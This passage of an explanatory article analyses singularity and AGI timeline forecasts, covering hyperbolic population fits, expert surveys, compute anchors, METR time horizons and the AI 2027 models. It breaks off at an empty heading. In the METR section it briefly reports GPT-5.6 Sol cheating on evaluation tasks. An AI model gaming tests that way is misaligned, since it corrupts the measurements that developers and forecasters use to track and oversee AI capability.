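Another demographer, Peter McDonald, said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had extrapolated 66 years ahead, so on McDonald's view, refining their curve would not have made the forecast reliable.

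Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna to mark the date. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports that superintelligent computers were on the agenda, along with antibiotic resistance and nuclear-armed dictators. The article moves from von Foerster's singularity to the predicted singularity in AI, but the two have little in common except the word and the idea of feedback. The 1960 fit used no data about machines, so its failure is evidence against dating a singularity by fitting a curve, but not directly against the prospect of superhuman AI.

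### Later fits

Other researchers have since fitted similar curves to longer or different records. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) used world population, economic output and financial indices, and found them compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov worked from a list of turning points that begins with the origin of life and ends in the late twentieth century. The gaps between them get shorter, and if each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, they add up to a finite length of time and so point to a date, just as the halving intervals do. Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list and got 2027. He did the same with a list of milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used, and got 2029.

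David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible dates, with a median of 2047. Yakovenko used population, as von Foerster had, but with better data, and got 2030.

| Fit | Data | Date at which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960 | World population to 1958 | Late 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
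| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and financial indices | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's turning points | 2027 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | World population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Several of the fits share data, so the closeness of their dates is less impressive than it looks. The fits in the first, second and last rows all use population. Population also strongly influences Roodman's fit, because income per person changed little for most of history, so estimates of world output mostly follow estimates of population.

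None of these records measures AI. In 2026 Pedersen looked for hyperbolic growth in measures of AI progress, and the only series that curved towards a finite date was a count of research papers. Researchers can write more papers about a subject without AI improving at the same pace, so that date may only mark a surge of interest.

Translated, a translation company, does measure what machines can do, by recording how long professional editors take per word to correct machine translations. This time has been falling, and the company extrapolated that by about 2030 it would be no longer than the time needed to correct a person's translation. Newspapers and websites have reported this as a date for the singularity, but it is a company's claim about its own data and concerns a single skill. Translated calculated when a falling line would cross a threshold it chose, not when a curve would become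 infinite, so its method is closer to the hardware forecasts than to von Foerster's.

### How much the date depends on the analyst

Lists of turning points are the weakest data in the table, because the analyst decides what counts as a turning point. People also know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so almost any list will have shorter gaps towards its end. A historian who drew up such a list in 1900 would probably have found the turning points clustered around 1900.

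Small changes to the last entries in the list shift the predicted date by many years. Suppose each gap is a third as long as the one before, and the last gap was 40 years. The remaining gaps then add up to 20 years. If the analyst decides that the last turning point came 10 years later, the last gap becomes 50 years, the remaining gaps add up to 25, and the predicted date moves 15 years later.

Population figures are less subjective, but they don't fix the date either, because a later T can be offset by a larger k. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried three dates for the population singularity and found an exponent for each: 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, shows that a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also produce a reasonably good fit. Yakovenko prefers 2030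 because it also lets him fit the data after 2000, though that fit depends on growth slowing in the particular way he assumes.

The choice of period matters even more. Yakovenko found that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700, and hyperbolically only after that. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 has a singularity in 3130, while the curve for 1700 to 2000 has one in 2030. The Industrial Revolution, which he credits with the change, therefore brought the date forward by 1,100 years, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier data. Von Foerster and his colleagues' claim that Napoleon could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 30 years assumes that he would have known which equation to use.

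### Why the infinity is so easy to remove

One commentator in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". This is mathematically correct. In the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = aN², N becomes infinite, but if a small term is subtracted, so that dN/dt = aN² − bN³, N levels off at a/b. While N is still only 1% of that ceiling, the extra term slows growth by just 1%, which would be very hard to see in historical data.

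A researcher with population data up to 1930 would have had almost no way to tell a curve that reaches a singularity from one that peaks, as Yakovenko's formula shows. It replaces T − t, the number of years left until his date of 2030, with the square root of (T − t)² + 32². This changes the predicted population by less than 1% in 1730 and by about 5% in 1930, and even the 5% is less than the typical error in von Foerster's fit. For 2030, the original formula gives an infinite population, while Yakovenko's gives a peak of 8.23 billion, followed by a decline.

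The shape of the curve also depends on what the resistance limits. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier limited the number of people added each year instead of the population itself, which makes population level off and never fall. Yakovenko rejects that version because it requires the yearly increase to peak at the singularity date, and the increase peaked decades before 2030.

His own version may soon prove wrong. The figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already above his maximum, four years before the predicted peak. The comparison isn't exact, because he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations. Even so, population would have to stop growing almost at once to fit his curve.

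### Does the infinity mark a change of regime?

Defenders of these fits agree that nothing becomes infinite, and read the date as a sign that the old pattern of growth has to end. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) makes this point about von Foerster's equation, saying that the doubling time was heading for zero, so a fundamental change of some kind had to be coming. Johansen and Sornette took their date to signal an abrupt transition to a new regime, and thought the slowdown in population growth showed that it had already begun. Roodman treats the infinity in his model as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast.

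This is a reasonable interpretation, and it was right that population growth would change fundamentally. But the change started in the 1960s, some sixty years before the predicted date, and growth slowed, whereas Vinge and Good expected an explosion. If either counts as the new regime, and if it can begin sixty years early, then hardly any outcome would prove the forecast wrong.

Yakovenko suggests that the change came so early because hyperbolic growth has to break down once the time left before the singularity is comparable to a human lifetime, the timescale on which people are born, grow up and have children. Machines don't have to wait for a generation to grow up, so someone who expects an AI singularity can argue that hyperbolic growth in AI could continue until much closer to the singularity. It would still break down at some point, because running experiments and building chip factories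 also take time. To estimate when, an analyst would need to know how short those steps can become, and a curve fitted to past data doesn't contain that information.

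## What dates do surveys and forecasting platforms give?

People who build AI may know things about its future that past trends don't show, and pollsters have been asking them for dates since the 1970s. In most of the larger surveys, the date by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving falls between 2040 and the early 2060s, well after Vinge's window ends in 2030. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Most are also dates for human-level AI, and many respondents doubt that a singularity would quickly follow.

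### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

For a survey published in 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) about milestones such as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person. The median respondent gave a machine an even chance of passing the test by about 2040. But people who attend an AGI conference probably already think AGI is achievable fairly soon.

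The same problem affects Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which collected 170 replies in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

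### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoids this kind of selection by writing to everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace has led four rounds of its survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 researchers replied to the first round, in 2016. The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

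Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. That can be a year hardly any respondent would choose. If half of them were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would be 50% throughout the seventy years in between.

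The 50% date barely moved between the first two rounds, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes. In the newest round it is 2042. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. From 2016 to 2024, the expected wait shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are elapsed time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion.

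Most of the change came in the year after the launch of ChatGPT, but the researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than their overall forecast. The 2022 and 2023 rounds both asked about the same 32 tasks, and the 50% dates for these moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the 32, they moved later. Part of the reason for the smaller shift must be that a task already expected within ten years can't move thirteen years closer. Even so, the difference means that some of the jump may reflect general excitement rather than new knowledge of how hard the problem is.

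Forecasts haven't always moved in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which respondents gave a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Its organisers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, so the change may be noise.

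### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines can do them better and more cheaply than people. The dates for occupations and tasks are decades apart, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do any job made up of those tasks.

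| Round | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Respondents get one of the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Another is that people who get the question about occupations must first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind them of obstacles that people overlook when they read "every task". Some may also think of physical work only when the question mentions occupations,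 or may answer about adoption despite the instructions.

A smaller change in wording also affects the dates. Half the respondents give the year by which they expect the probability to reach a set level, and the rest give the probability for a set year. In 2023 the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The pattern was the same in Grace (2022), at 29 years and 46. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

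These effects are as large as the changes of opinion that make the news. A writer can accurately quote 2042 from the newest round, but leaving out 2098 makes the date 56 years earlier. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a single year. Pooling tasks and occupations, it estimates a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is closer to what the respondents believe than a single year is.

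### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

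The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, which is easy to overlook. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and put half of that chance before 2050, so their overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. They put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is clearly too strong.

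To qualify as AGI here, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. This definition excludes plumbing and surgery, which AI Impacts includes, and allows a higher price. The 2050 date is later than the 2042 in AI Impacts' newest round even though the target is easier. A likely reason is the different mix of people.

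The question is also about what panelists will say, because somebody has to judge whether a system qualifies. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, says the institute first presented the answer to a similar question as a plain probability, then corrected it after criticism. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will judge that AI in 2030 most resembles a "rapid" progress scenario. Someone could be quite sure of that 23% and still think the rapid scenario very unlikely.

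### Metaculus and a newer poll

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Its dates have moved earlier by more than those of the surveys. Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review of expert forecasts, reports that the site's median forecast for AGI was about fifty years away in 2020 but had moved to 2031 by December 2024. An AI Impacts survey of researchers that same month gave 2042 for every task.

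The dates differ partly because the forecasts use different criteria. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car. Fixed tests make the question easier to settle than a vote among panelists. But a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most jobs. The 2031 forecast would then be correct even though human-level AI, as AI Impacts defines it, had not been achieved.

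The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in the first days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expects it around 2029 to 2031, more than ten years before AI Impacts' date. However, the sample was small and the definition of AGI was loose, requiring only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Just over half of the researchers also thought AGI would still need a fundamental breakthrough, which seems at odds with such early dates.

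### After human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives between 2040 and 2050, superintelligence could come as late as 2080. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median estimates were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them, and a 20% chance that technology worldwide would improve explosively in those two years.

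AI Impacts has also asked respondents directly about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the version that *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. About half of respondents thought the argument at least as likely to be right as wrong. This result is not directly comparable with the much less favourable 10% and 20% from 2016, because the question allows five years instead of two and presents a plausible chain of reasoning just before asking respondents to judge it.

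In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This counts against an intelligence explosion, which depends on a vast increase in research effort. If the respondents are right that effort matters less than cheap computing, automated researchers might speed up progress less than the argument for an explosion assumes. The evidence is shaky, because suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100% and may have misread the question. Halving the number of researchers is also very different from multiplying it by a thousand.

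More recent interviews suggest that the idea of an intelligence explosion has become familiar. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as though it followed naturally from automating AI research. They differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be.

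The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, which is close to how Vinge described the singularity. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Their answers to the AGI question imply roughly a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. Although the questions differ, these figures suggest the experts think that if AGI arrives by then, it is about as likely to come without a transformation on Vinge's scale as with one.

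### Who answers, and what they can know

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 15% of those contacted took part. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, which is fairly good evidence against such a bias in the risk estimates.

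The known biases probably have the opposite effect on dates, and a more balanced sample might well give an earlier one. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI eleven years earlier than the rest, and they were less likely to respond. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest round, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

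Respondents would still disagree even with better sampling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. When people with access to the same evidence disagree this much, the average of their answers depends heavily on who replied.

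Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and surveys collect dates without the reasoning needed to check them. Short-term results haven't yet shown whose dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups had forecast 2025 about equally well. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

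## How are the current forecasts for 2027 to 2030 made?

The best-known recent forecasts for 2027 to 2030 come with a calculation that anyone can check, unlike survey answers. Some forecasters compare the computing power needed to train human-level AI with what developers will be able to afford. Some extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and others write a detailed scenario and back it with a simulation. In November 2026 the group that published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, moved its forecast for an AI that can replace human AI researchers into 2027. The main reason was one estimate of how fast a single company is progressing.

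### Comparing the computing needed with the computing affordable

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a computer would be fast enough to run something like a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when developers could afford to train such a system, which takes far more computing than running it. Her calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
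2. Lower that requirement each year, because algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest training run could use each year, from the price of computing and the amount a developer would spend.
4. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

The first step is the hard one, and Cotra approached it with six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds). The highest is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to anchors between these two and arrived at a 50% chance by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research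 would be enough.

By 2023, developers had used more than 10^24 operations in a single training run, and no such transformation followed. This counts against the unadjusted version of the lowest anchor, which Cotra had already adjusted upwards and given little weight. It provides almost no evidence about the other seventeen orders of magnitude in the range.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI that can do some share of the work also does that share of the research on chips and algorithms, so developers reach the requirement sooner. His median estimate for takeoff, the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, was about three years.

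Both models assume that capability depends on one number, the amount of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, still uses that number in its own simulation, but conceded in August 2026 that the idea "seems increasingly fraught".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can already do instead of estimating what human-level AI would require. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

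Forecasters use task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing any one of them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a human expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, describes the procedure:

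1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
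3. Each AI attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computing. Reviewers look for cheating.
4. Researchers fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task, and read off where it crosses 50%.

The curve in the last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

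where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to a comment in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. These two points imply that b is about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 about a 17% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of around half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, but it shows how much longer a 50% horizon can be than the tasks one could safely delegate.

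### How fast does the horizon double?

METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and possibly less since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The new doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

Other estimates of the recent pace are slower. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024. By early 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters were using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. People who follow the measure closely have made forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low. Greenblatt had thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 fell well short. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made a forecast for 2026 in mid-January and found it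 clearly too conservative by early March.

METR also tried fitting linear and hyperbolic curves to the data up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better than either. The forecaster therefore has to pick a threshold, as with the hardware trend.

Forecasters often choose a working month of 167 hours as the target. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 167 is a factor of 13.9, or about 3.8 doublings, which would take 338 days at 89 days each. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings from 12 hours.

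| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

All six dates come from the same measurement. People who get 2027 from METR's trend are using the recent pace or the lower threshold, while those who get 2030 are using the long-run pace and the higher threshold.

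The starting value matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months.

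A bigger worry is that the doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizons passed through this easier range around 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, from a few hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026.

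Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no measure with equal units. If so, the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" applies to hours on METR's tasks and may not hold for capability itself.

### What a 50% success rate does not show

An AI with a horizon of one working month could not replace an employee for a month. METR gives several reasons. The people it times are new to the task, whereas an employee knows the codebase and remembers last week's meeting. The tasks are also much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no program to score it. The AI's performance was substantially lower when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

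The 50% is also an average over different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer gives it one of the tasks it always fails, asking again won't help.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas outside software, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons were very different, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses how widely people share the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers, and its main objection is also that the tasks are unrealistic.

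OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since estimated how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two or three hours, five months after METR had estimated a leading model's horizon at 16 hours or more on METR's own tasks.

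In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data like these that METR's chart and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is widening. He relies on the 80% level, where he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

He is probably right about the gap, but the claim about growth depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and both 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, this pattern would be expected if agents were attempting much harder work without becoming much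 more dependable, and forecasts based on the 50% horizon would not reflect that.

### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on its tracker. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the model's time horizon was already at that limit.

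Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice of how to score cheating would move a forecast by about a year and a half.

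METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

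These results matter for the 2027 forecasts because an AI could reach a very long horizon on tasks whose answers a program can check and still need people to decide what to work on. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass such checks, but no program can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

### *AI 2027* and its timeline model

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The company has an AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027, one that outperforms its best researchers by that summer, and superintelligence by the end of the year.

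The people who worked on the scenario disagreed about its timeline. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

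That forecast included a simulation that extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly targeting this assumption.

This assumption has the same problem as von Foerster's curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Starting in early 2025, the horizon would become infinite around the end of 2028, however short it was to begin with. Ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 40 and thirty take 43. If AI had started out a thousand times worse, it would need thirty doublings instead of twenty, but the forecast date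 would move by less than four months. With ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes 4.5 months, it would move by 45 months. The measured horizon that the forecast appears to rest on therefore has hardly any effect on the result.

Titotal also found that the model fitted METR's earlier data poorly when run backwards, and that a graph the authors had shared to illustrate the model showed a different curve from the one it used. Titotal argued that many different curves fit so few data points, and that people shouldn't base major decisions on one of them.

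Lifland accepted several of these corrections, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. He and his co-authors defended superexponential growth with conceptual arguments. They argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon is infinite, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. They also thought that later doublings should need fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills needed to manage a two-month one. In their view, people have to plan for AI, and a flawed but explicit model is a better basis for planning than an intuition nobody can inspect.

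The defence makes some acceleration plausible at some point, but it doesn't establish when it would start or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The early evidence also gave the forecast little support. A reader commenting on tdo's post noted that the scenario's superexponential line reached four-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks that August. The AI Futures Project now concedes much of titotal's argument, saying that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is and that this "can lead to vastly different predictions".

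### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model. The model first estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and finally how automated research feeds back into AI progress.

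Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both men had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, so at his doubling time of four months, this change alone brought his date forward by about six months.

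In August 2026 the group added two ways to estimate the Automated Coder's arrival date without using METR's horizon. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters would expect when the Automated Coder arrives. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the uplift is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. The forecasters assume this gain grows exponentially.

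Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a gain (the uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so it reaches 19 in May 2028.

The starting value matters a great deal here, and the evidence for it is inconsistent. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other two values unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives around September 2027 if the uplift is 4 and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

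Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. He also noted that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

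### The revision of November 2026

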